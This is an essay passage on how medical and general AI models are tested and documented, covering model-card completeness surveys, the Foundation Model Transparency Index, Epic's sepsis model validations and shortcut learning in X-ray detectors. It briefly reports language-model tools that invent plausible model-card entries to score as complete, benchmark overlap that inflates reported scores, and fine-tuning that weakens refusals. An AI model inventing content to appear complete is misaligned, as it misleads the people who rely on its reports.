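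With 304 cases, the margin of error on the 83% is only about four percentage points, so luck can't account for the lead. The result is strong evidence that the system solves written-up cases much better than a general physician working alone. Testing established this without any explanation of the underlying networks, and no such explanation could have replaced the test. The result is a good reason to try the system in a hospital, and perhaps to let doctors consult it for a second opinion. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), which covers an OpenAI model that outperformed physicians in another *Science* study, similarly recommends that doctors use such models to supplement their own judgement until prospective studies are in.

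The size of Microsoft's lead depends on the comparison. The system was right nearly four times as often as physicians without references, but only 2.3 times as often as those who had them. Specialist teams, who often handle such cases in practice, did not take part.

The test also leaves out much of what happens to real patients. Each of the 304 patients had an illness unusual enough to publish, and doctors had already settled the diagnosis. Such cases can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with flu and send them for a painful biopsy. The emergency cases help with this, but a missed heart attack counts the same in a simple percentage as confusing two harmless rashes. Real patients also forget symptoms or get worse while waiting for results. Their doctors may ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one, and sometimes a better diagnosis doesn't change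 the treatment. So the 83% supports a narrower claim than the title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. This should show whether the system can handle real people's answers. As EconoTimes describes it, though, the study would not measure recoveries. To find out whether patients do better with the system, researchers would need to randomly assign them to care with or without it and follow both groups.

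### Software and patients change

Critics of the comparison with drugs point out that a drug trial tests a fixed substance, whereas a vendor can update a model overnight. Even an unchanged model will receive different patient data when a new virus arrives or the hospital buys new scanners.

MAI-DxO is a good example, because it directs language models made by several companies. In the 2025 version of the study, it raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. In the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) writes that the best results in the 2026 study came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. If Microsoft switches to a newer model, the system may well improve, but the 83% will describe a version that hospitals no longer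 use.

This objection shows that one trial can't settle the matter for good, but a hospital can still rely on tests by repeating them after each update and checking in between. Drugs can also become less effective. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic even though its contents stay the same, so doctors monitor resistance.

But repeated testing is slow. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. If a hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need to follow roughly 70 ill patients to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall. With ten such patients a month, that takes seven months, during which the model misses about 14 patients instead of 7. Knowing something about what the network learned could shorten the delay. The kidney networks that D'Amour and colleagues studied used information about when doctors ordered blood tests. A hospital that knew this would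 retest its model on the day it changed the ward routine, instead of waiting for errors to accumulate.

### When to overrule the tool

A trial shows how well a diagnostic tool performs on average, but when a diagnosis looks wrong, the doctor must judge whether the tool has erred for that patient. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* concludes that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate it better.

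The scores on Microsoft's emergency cases give a rough idea of what this ability would be worth. If the system's errors and the physicians' errors were independent, 100 patients would divide like this:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 38 | 42 |
| System wrong | 9 | 11 |

A physician who always accepted the system's answer would be right about 80 patients, and one who always overruled it would be right about 47. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the system is right about four times in five, so overruling it on a hunch is usually a mistake. A physician who knew exactly when to overrule it would be right about 89, nine more than by always accepting its answer. A perfect explanation could add at most those nine here, and probably fewer, because some of the same cases are likely to be hard for both physicians and the system.

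The need is therefore real, and average accuracy doesn't meet it, but current explanations may not meet it either. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the debate, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. If a saliency map looks just as sensible when the network is wrong, it won't help a doctor find the nine patients.

Other information can help without explaining the network. Doctors often have information the model wasn't given, such as what a relative has just told them, and a card that lists the model's inputs lets them see this. Developers can also test whether a model's mistakes cluster where its scores are close to the threshold, and warn users about that range if they do. A doctor using a system like MAI-DxO can see which tests it ordered and repeat the one the diagnosis depends on. The result is evidence about the patient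 that gives the doctor a reason to accept or reject the diagnosis.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque tools that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who can't tell when the tool is wrong is a weak safeguard, though wanting a doctor to be able to step in is reasonable. A trial of an autonomous tool is also simpler in one way, because its results don't depend on how doctors respond to the tool's advice.

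### Conditions nobody thought to test

The last objection is that a test covers only the conditions someone thought to include, so a model can pass because the researchers measured the wrong thing. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues tested language models on several stages of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, listing the illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms. Scoring only the final answers would have missed that weakness, which could matter a good deal when a patient first arrives and little information is available.

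This is a serious problem for tests on stored data, where a developer has to choose the images and decide how to split the results, but less so for a trial that enrols every eligible patient at several hospitals. If some of those hospitals print scanner marks on the images of both healthy and ill patients, network B will do badly there even if nobody in the trial has thought about scanner marks. This is the main reason to prefer a trial to a longer list of subgroups.

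But a trial can't show how a tool will perform at a hospital unlike those that took part, and it can miss rare failures. If researchers follow 300 patients and see no case of a particular dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a tool used on 100,000 patients a year would make the error 1,000 times. A larger trial would lower that limit but cost more, while a developer who knew which feature caused the error could look for it directly. Tests therefore don't make explanations unnecessary, although it doesn't follow that anyone can yet produce an explanation good enough to find such errors.

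## How complete and accurate published cards are

A hospital that cares only about test results still depends on the developer to report them. Researchers have counted what developers report, mostly on Hugging Face, where a program can download every public card. These counts cover many cards but are easy to misread, because most record only whether a card mentions a topic, and a mention may tell the reader very little.

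### Cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* examined some 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Only 42.8% of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Hugging Face was far bigger by 2025, when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million of its models and found that 67% had a card. The median card was about 238 words long. The shortest had 11 characters and the longest about 2.8 million words.

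Many cards are short because they describe modified versions of existing models. A developer downloads a finished model, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new examples) or compresses it, and uploads the result as a new model. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over several generations. Laufer and colleagues found that cards get shorter from parent to descendant and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the parent's test results may no longer describe the new model. A shorter card might be acceptable for a compressed copy if it links to the original.

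These percentages also count every model equally, including the large majority that hardly anyone uses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2.67 million public models on the site in February 2026. Excluding recent uploads and very small files left about 967,000. Only 66,909 of those had at least two likes. Within that group, the popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to papers. So the missing cards probably matter less than the 2025 figure of one model in three suggests.

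A good card might make a model popular, or a well-funded team might produce both a good card and a popular model. *What's documented in AI?* examined this question with an experiment on 42 popular models. A Hugging Face employee on the research team spent about 40 minutes writing each new card, and the team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as controls.

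Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while their controls showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than those of their controls. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and would have affected the controls too. Since the larger batch showed no benefit, these results are weak evidence that cards attract users.

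### The sections developers leave out

*What's documented in AI?* also used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. The right-hand column covers the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

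Developers wrote mostly about how they trained the model and much less about how well it worked. Only 27% of evaluation sections discussed performance figures, which means about 4% of all cards did. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers sorted sentences by topic and could have missed figures that appeared only in a table.

The results that developers did report were usually averages over a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that model cards were created to provide. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten cards, five of them from a pool that earlier studies had praised. All ten explained the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Few described the factors that affect accuracy, although the template has a section for them. Ten cards are too few to estimate a percentage, but the omission is more significant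 because half the cards came from the praised pool.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered evaluation metrics and about 65% mentioned safety tests. The 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the 15% from three years earlier. The earlier study counted every card on the site, including those of abandoned student projects, and looked for particular sections. The later one used a small sample of varied models and counted even superficial mentions.

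Interpretability had the worst coverage of the 11 topics in that sample, and over 80% of cards omitted it. The cards that covered it didn't necessarily explain what their networks had learned, since a developer could cover the topic with a few saliency maps. The original template had no prompt for interpretability, and the new list of fields that Mamirov and colleagues propose doesn't include it either.

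The cards in the sample also depart widely from the fixed format. The researchers found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A buyer comparing two models would first have to match the headings in one card to those in the other.

### Models that other people adapt

Nearly all popular language models with openly released weights at least have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded of these models. All but two had a card, and 75% of the 500 had some safety-related content.

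They argue that these cards don't give people who build on the models the information they need. Many safety sections warn only that the model may produce harmful content, and leave out how the developer tested for it, what went wrong in the tests, and what kinds of request get past the safeguards. For example, a clinic might fine-tune such a model on its own letters to draft replies to patients. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so the clinic should repeat the developer's safety tests afterwards, but it can't do that if the card doesn't describe them.

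Chae and colleagues also point to what they call hidden heritage. Developers often train one model on text that another model generated, or on another model's judgements of good and bad answers. The new model can pick up the older one's biases and habits of refusal. Cards rarely disclose this consistently, so someone adapting the model can't tell where its behaviour came from. This complaint is stronger than the one about vague warnings, because the clinic could design its own safety tests but couldn't easily work out from the weights which other models had supplied the training text.

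The 75% is less informative, because the researchers found safety content by searching for keywords. A card that mentions bias once in a standard disclaimer would count, and one that links to a long safety report might not. By this keyword measure, a model's downloads hardly predict how much its card says about safety ($R^2$ below 0.01), whereas Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards with more code. These findings can both be true if users reward developers for instructions on running a model but not for listing its failures. The 500 models were also all very popular, which makes any effect of popularity harder to see.

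### Epic's model briefs and the FDA's public summaries

Hospitals had structured documents about predictive models before the federal disclosure rule. Epic, the record vendor, gave its customers a "model brief" for each of its models. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Jonathan Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 of these briefs with 15 published guidelines on what developers should report. Together, the guidelines listed 220 different items. The median brief included 39% of them, with a range of 31% to 47%.

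The omissions are less serious than the total suggests, because no single guideline asked for all 220 items and 77 of them appeared in only one guideline. All 12 briefs gave the definition of the outcome, the AUROC, the results of internal validation and the intended clinical use, which most guidelines request. The gaps were in external validation, the uncertainty of the results, the treatment of missing data, and results by race or sex. A hospital could therefore learn that a model had worked on its developer's patients, but often couldn't tell whether it had worked on other patients. The researchers gave Epic their findings, and Epic improved its documentation, which makes this one of the few known cases in which an audit of cards changed them.

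Public information about FDA-reviewed devices is less complete. The agency usually publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorises a device. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 points, such as training data, test data and accuracy. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure, and nearly half reported no clinical study. The FDA issued principles for good practice in 2021, and later summaries scored only about 0.9 points higher.

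With a score of 3.3, the public summaries aren't a reliable way for a hospital to compare two of these devices. The FDA's reviewers also see confidential documents, so the score doesn't show that the agency authorised the devices on almost no evidence. When ONC repealed the source attributes, it argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA. But even for the tools the FDA reviews, its public summaries would not replace the lost entries, since they give customers less information than a vendor's brief that defined the outcome and reported the AUROC.

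### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards for general-purpose models, by contrast, are too long, yet they can still omit what an outsider most wants to know. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns these documents into trading cards, lists the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, more than a hundred times the Hugging Face median.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure such omissions with a yearly index of 100 yes-or-no indicators, for example whether a company has disclosed the size of its training data. A company earns a point for each indicator it satisfies in a system card or any other public source. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies, which scored an average of about 41 out of 100.

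| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often with too little detail about the method for anyone to repeat the tests.

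The average was 58 in 2024, so it seems to have fallen sharply, but part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, and the researchers also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. In 2024, every company in the index submitted its own report. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), only seven did in 2025, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they publish new information in the process.

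But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still scored among the top three. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the revised questions are unlikely to explain all of that, since Amazon lost only two points and Google six.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. This modestly supports the view that buyers can get information by asking for it, since a bank or hospital, unlike a chatbot subscriber, can make documentation a condition of a contract. But with only four such companies, other explanations are possible. For example, less famous companies may have more to gain from a high score.

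Scores also depend heavily on the checklist. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, which also appeared in December 2025, ranked xAI among the highest-scoring developers, at about 80%. It gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and serious risks, such as help with weapons, and only 15% to data. The Stanford index gives 34 of its 100 points to the resources that go into a model, including data, labour and computing power. The two projects also scored different models and gathered evidence differently, and the *Atlas* used language models to do the marking. A company can be fairly open about safety tests and disclose almost nothing about training data, so a buyer should look at the individual items before relying on the total.

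### Late and missing cards

Companies sometimes release a general-purpose model without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. Doshi's reason would have been a good one if only a few testers had access.

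In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and therefore wouldn't get one of its own. This explanation makes sense if system cards are meant to report new dangers, since a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to pose any. It is less convincing if the cards are also for customers, because a company choosing a model to summarise legal documents needs to know how often GPT-4.1 makes things up, whether or not a stronger model exists.

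xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card for it only in August, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had in fact tested the model for dangerous capabilities. For those six weeks, outsiders had to take this on trust. Cards have since become routine for the best-known models, and Free Systems had indexed 28 from nine developers by September 2026.

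### Stated figures that are wrong

Empty sections are easy to count, but checking a reported result means repeating the test. For an AUROC, that takes the model and a set of labelled patients. None of the Hugging Face surveys repeated any tests, so they don't estimate how many published results are wrong. *What's documented in AI?* also contains a small error that readers can find with a calculator. Its text gives the share of models with cards as 44.2%, but its counts (32,111 of 74,970) come to 42.8%.

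The Texas settlement that California cited in its defence of the federal rule resolved a rare public dispute about a specific figure. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such measures.

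A sceptical reader could have questioned that figure without access to the software. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need doctors to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors. If a card states how many outputs the developer checked and who checked them, readers can judge whether those checks could support its claims.

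A figure can also be correct but belong to a different model. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version optimised for conversation, as its announcement mentioned, rather than the version it released for download, which later ranked about thirtieth. Outside researchers found that Epic's sepsis model did much worse than Epic had reported, but they tested it on different patients, so their result doesn't show that Epic's figure was false.

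Overlap between training and test data is a more common worry with language models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them, with their answers, were in the text the developer used for training. If the model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the others, the developer will report a score of 75%. That score is calculated correctly, but users should expect 70% on new questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data. Readers therefore can't tell which published scores are inflated by overlap, or by how much.

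Who checks a card depends on the kind of model. Nobody reviews a Hugging Face card before it appears, as *What's documented in AI?* points out, whereas a journal would send a paper to referees. The FDA's staff examine the evidence for a medical device. For the largest language models, only some companies let outsiders run tests before release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. Assessing a model's abilities is different from auditing the numbers in its card.

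### Cards that language models write

If developers leave sections empty because writing is tedious, a language model could write them. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) built two tools that use a language model in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. One moves the contents of an existing card into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, which would help standardize the 947 section names. The other writes a new card from the paper, settings files and other material the developer has published with the model.

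Both tools might invent content. To test the first, the researchers used a language model to break each original card into a list of single facts, which two of the researchers corrected by hand. For example, a sentence describing Stable Diffusion, an image generator, became three facts: what type of model it is, that it can produce realistic pictures, and that it accepts any text as input. They then checked the reorganised card for missing facts and for statements that weren't on the list. The tool lost a median of 4.5% of the facts and rarely invented any.

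Writing a card from scratch is harder. Of 48 drafts, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the median faulty draft had one section with an error. The errors were typically speculation or citations that didn't support the statement. The 48 models were also favourable cases, because Toma and colleagues had chosen popular ones whose developers had already written at least 1,000 words about them. The quality of a draft depended mainly on whether a research paper was available, and many models without a card also lack a paper.

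A draft with one wrong section could still be useful if someone who knows the model reads it before publication. It would probably save most of the 40 minutes that the Hugging Face employee spent on each card. But a busy developer might publish the draft unread. A made-up sentence about limitations reads as smoothly as a true one, and the buyer has no list of facts to check it against.

Larger tests suggest that the task itself is part of why systems invent details. For *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each consisting of a paper, its code and its Hugging Face page. Language models drafted and edited a reference card for each set using all three sources, and people rated a sample of these cards for quality. The systems being tested saw only the paper. The researchers found that systems that filled in more fields tended to be less faithful to the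 source.

The benchmark of language models that draft model cards measures completeness as the share of the reference card's fields that the draft fills in, correctly or not. If the reference card has 20 fields and the paper has information for 15, a system that leaves the other five blank scores 75%, while one that makes them up scores 100%. The benchmark catches this by having other language models rate quality separately, but the Hugging Face surveys that search for keywords or headings don't measure quality. As more developers use language models to draft cards, the share of cards with a limitations section could rise quickly without readers learning anything new about the models.

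*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that is designed to fill gaps even when the model's own documents contain nothing on the subject. The system first extracts what it can from the model's paper and page. For any field still empty, it finds the cards of similar models and writes an entry based on theirs. Language model judges rated the resulting cards about as highly as those written by people, and human judges ranked the system second among the methods compared.

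Borrowing is fairly safe for entries such as the software a model needs. It is a bad way to fill in limitations or test results, because two models with the same design and similar data can fail on different patients, as the experiments with random seeds showed. If the entry for external validation is blank, a hospital can see that the model may not have been tested elsewhere. A plausible entry adapted from another model's card would hide this. Toma and colleagues took the safer approach and instructed their reorganising tool to write "Not available" wherever the original card lacked the information.

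## Whether the results in a card hold in a new hospital

Even a complete and accurate card can mislead a hospital if the developer's results don't hold for the hospital's own patients. A well-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

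### The first version at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this figure on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. About 7% of the stays (2,552) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Chance gives 0.5, so the model's margin over chance was at most half of what Epic had reported.

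At a threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed about two-thirds of the stays with sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so the model's alerts would rarely have given them new information.

Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes, which hospital staff assign to claim payment. These codes record that a patient had sepsis but are a poor guide to when it began, so a test based on them can count a high score as a success even if it came after treatment had started. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the Michigan study's senior author, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not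 the one that matters to patients. The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected that suspicion.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair objection to the 33% and the 12%, which depend on the choice of threshold. But an AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a better one wouldn't have changed the 0.63.

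The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic could have printed the whole model on a card, so the opacity of neural networks doesn't explain its failure at Michigan. A careful reader would have had two reasons to doubt the reported AUROC, because the inputs included antibiotic orders and the outcome definition used billing codes, but couldn't have worked out that the AUROC at Michigan would be 0.63.

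Other hospitals' results also differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches what Epic had reported. A buyer who read Epic's figure of "0.76 to 0.83" couldn't tell where its own hospital would fall between 0.47 and 0.83.

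### The revised version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients before switching it on. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that range. They then tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had just begun using it:

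| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of all tested encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This time the results were close to what Epic had reported. The lowest of the four AUROCs was just below Epic's range, and two were above it. The new version also scored higher at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

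But the AUROC would have been a poor guide to the number of false alarms. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and Oregon the third best, yet a flagged patient in Oregon was more likely to have sepsis, because sepsis was over three times as common there. The thresholds differed even more. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied its threshold from another hospital's results could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

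The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour unless the patient had already had a blood count, since those scores are unreliable. In 30% of Michigan's sepsis encounters, the patient met the sepsis criteria within that hour and before a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. If those encounters count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases. How many patients are excluded this way depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works, which no vendor could put on a card.

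Every site had also trained the model on its own records, so the study can't show how the model would perform without local training. The 95 organisations using the second version in August 2025 therefore have up to 95 different sets of trained trees. A single card from Epic can describe the training method and the results at the first three sites, but each hospital would have to write its own card for the model it runs.

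### One model, one set of patients and several AUROCs

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England. The model scored patients in 198,494 encounters in 2024, and the researchers hid the scores from clinicians. They then compared the same scores for the same patients with each of three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition that US hospitals use in quality reports, 0.89 for the one most common in research, and 0.85 for the one the government uses for public health statistics.

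The choice of patients mattered more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank them below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for the research definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89, and a vendor could honestly put either number on a card.

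This may explain some of the differences between the four health systems in the other study. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less, which suggests that many were brief emergency visits. The data also fit a related explanation from Wong and colleagues, that the model is better at spotting sepsis in people who arrive with it than in patients who develop it during a long stay.

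It is less clear how much the second version helps a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a common response to suspected sepsis, the AUROC for the research definition fell to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found that it fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they moved the deadline forward to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. The two studies selected scores differently, so a hospital can't just average the results. The question is worth settling because an alert has little value if the doctor is already treating the patient.

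### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

The Epic studies show that results can change between hospitals but only partly explain why. Research on X-rays has traced some of these changes to particular shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used a third set, from Indiana University, as an outside test. Together, the three sets contained 158,323 X-rays.

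A network trained on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the images from Indiana. The researchers suspected that the network was using the hospital as a clue, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only about 1% of the NIH images did. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

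The researchers checked in two ways whether a network could be using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. First, they trained a network to identify the institution each image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue it could use was the small metal token that radiographers place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Then they built new training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each of two institutions. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the institutions it was trained on. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one of them, the score on those test images rose, but the score in Indiana did not rise as much. Since the researchers had changed only the disease rates, this is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

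A complete card could have exposed most of this. The training data section would have listed the share of pneumonia images from each institution, which would have alerted a statistician to the problem. Separate results for each institution would have removed the advantage the model gained from recognising the hospital, and the outside test would have shown the drop in performance. But a card that described the X-rays as one pooled set and reported only the 0.931 would have made the model look excellent.

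### COVID-19 detectors and image markings

Early in the pandemic, few hospitals had published X-rays of patients both with and without COVID-19. Many researchers therefore trained detectors on images of infected patients from one public collection and images of other patients from a second. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such detectors. Their AUROC was close to 1 on held-out images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

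To find the reason, they made saliency maps, which were often bright over the lungs but also over the image edges and printed letters and markers. They also trained another kind of network to alter an image of an uninfected patient until it resembled the infected ones, and its alterations included changes to the markings. Neither method proves that the detector relied on those features, so the researchers edited the X-rays directly. They swapped markers between images and moved the patients' shoulders within them, and the detector's scores changed.

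Here, one line in a card saying that every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another would have been enough to warn a hospital. With that split, any difference between the collections predicts the label perfectly. The card wouldn't have identified the markers or the shoulders, but a hospital could have rejected the detector without those details.

DeGrave and colleagues also point out that external validation, which catches shortcuts that differ between hospitals, can miss shortcuts that hospitals have in common. For example, very ill patients are often X-rayed lying down, so a network that reacts to posture could score well at a new hospital and still fail with patients who are infected but able to stand.

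A model's results can get worse even on different data from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) used two sets of chest X-rays from a single institution, covering overlapping periods of the pandemic. Their COVID-19 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on the set its training data came from and 0.67 on the other.

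### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. The AUROC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals whose images weren't used in training, although radiologists can't tell a patient's race from such images.

The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index predicted it barely better than chance (0.55), and the patients' diseases did only slightly better (0.61). The networks could still predict race when the researchers covered parts of the image or filtered out so much detail that a person could no longer recognise it as an X-ray. No single region or level of detail accounted for the result, and the researchers never found out what the networks were using.

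The study shows that X-rays contain information about race, and a network trained to detect pneumonia could make better predictions by using it if disease rates or diagnoses differ by race in the training data. The study doesn't prove that such a network does this, because the networks it tested were trained to detect race. A card for the pneumonia network could truthfully state that race wasn't an input. Reporting results by race would show whether the network makes more mistakes for Black patients, but not whether it had inferred anyone's race. The error rates are the most important thing for a hospital to know. Of these four X-ray studies, this one most strongly supports the view that a card can't state what a network learned.

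### Exam questions without the picture

General-purpose models that handle both text and images have a simpler version of the problem. Companies often report these models' scores on medical exam questions that include a scan or photograph. A reader will naturally assume that a high score means the model can interpret the picture.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested how much six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rely on images. Each model answered questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, first with the image and then with the text alone. Models that had scored about the same with the image had very different scores without it. Two model cards could therefore report the same result even though one model relies on the image much more than the other.

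A model can have legitimate reasons for doing well without the image. If the question describes a patient's age, symptoms and blood tests, a good doctor might also guess the diagnosis without seeing the image. A large drop in score when the image is removed can even be a good sign, because it means the model was using the image. The researchers therefore went on to test questions that can't be answered properly without the image, where a correct answer from the text alone is much more suspicious. The models date from 2025, so their scores are of little use to someone choosing a model now, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

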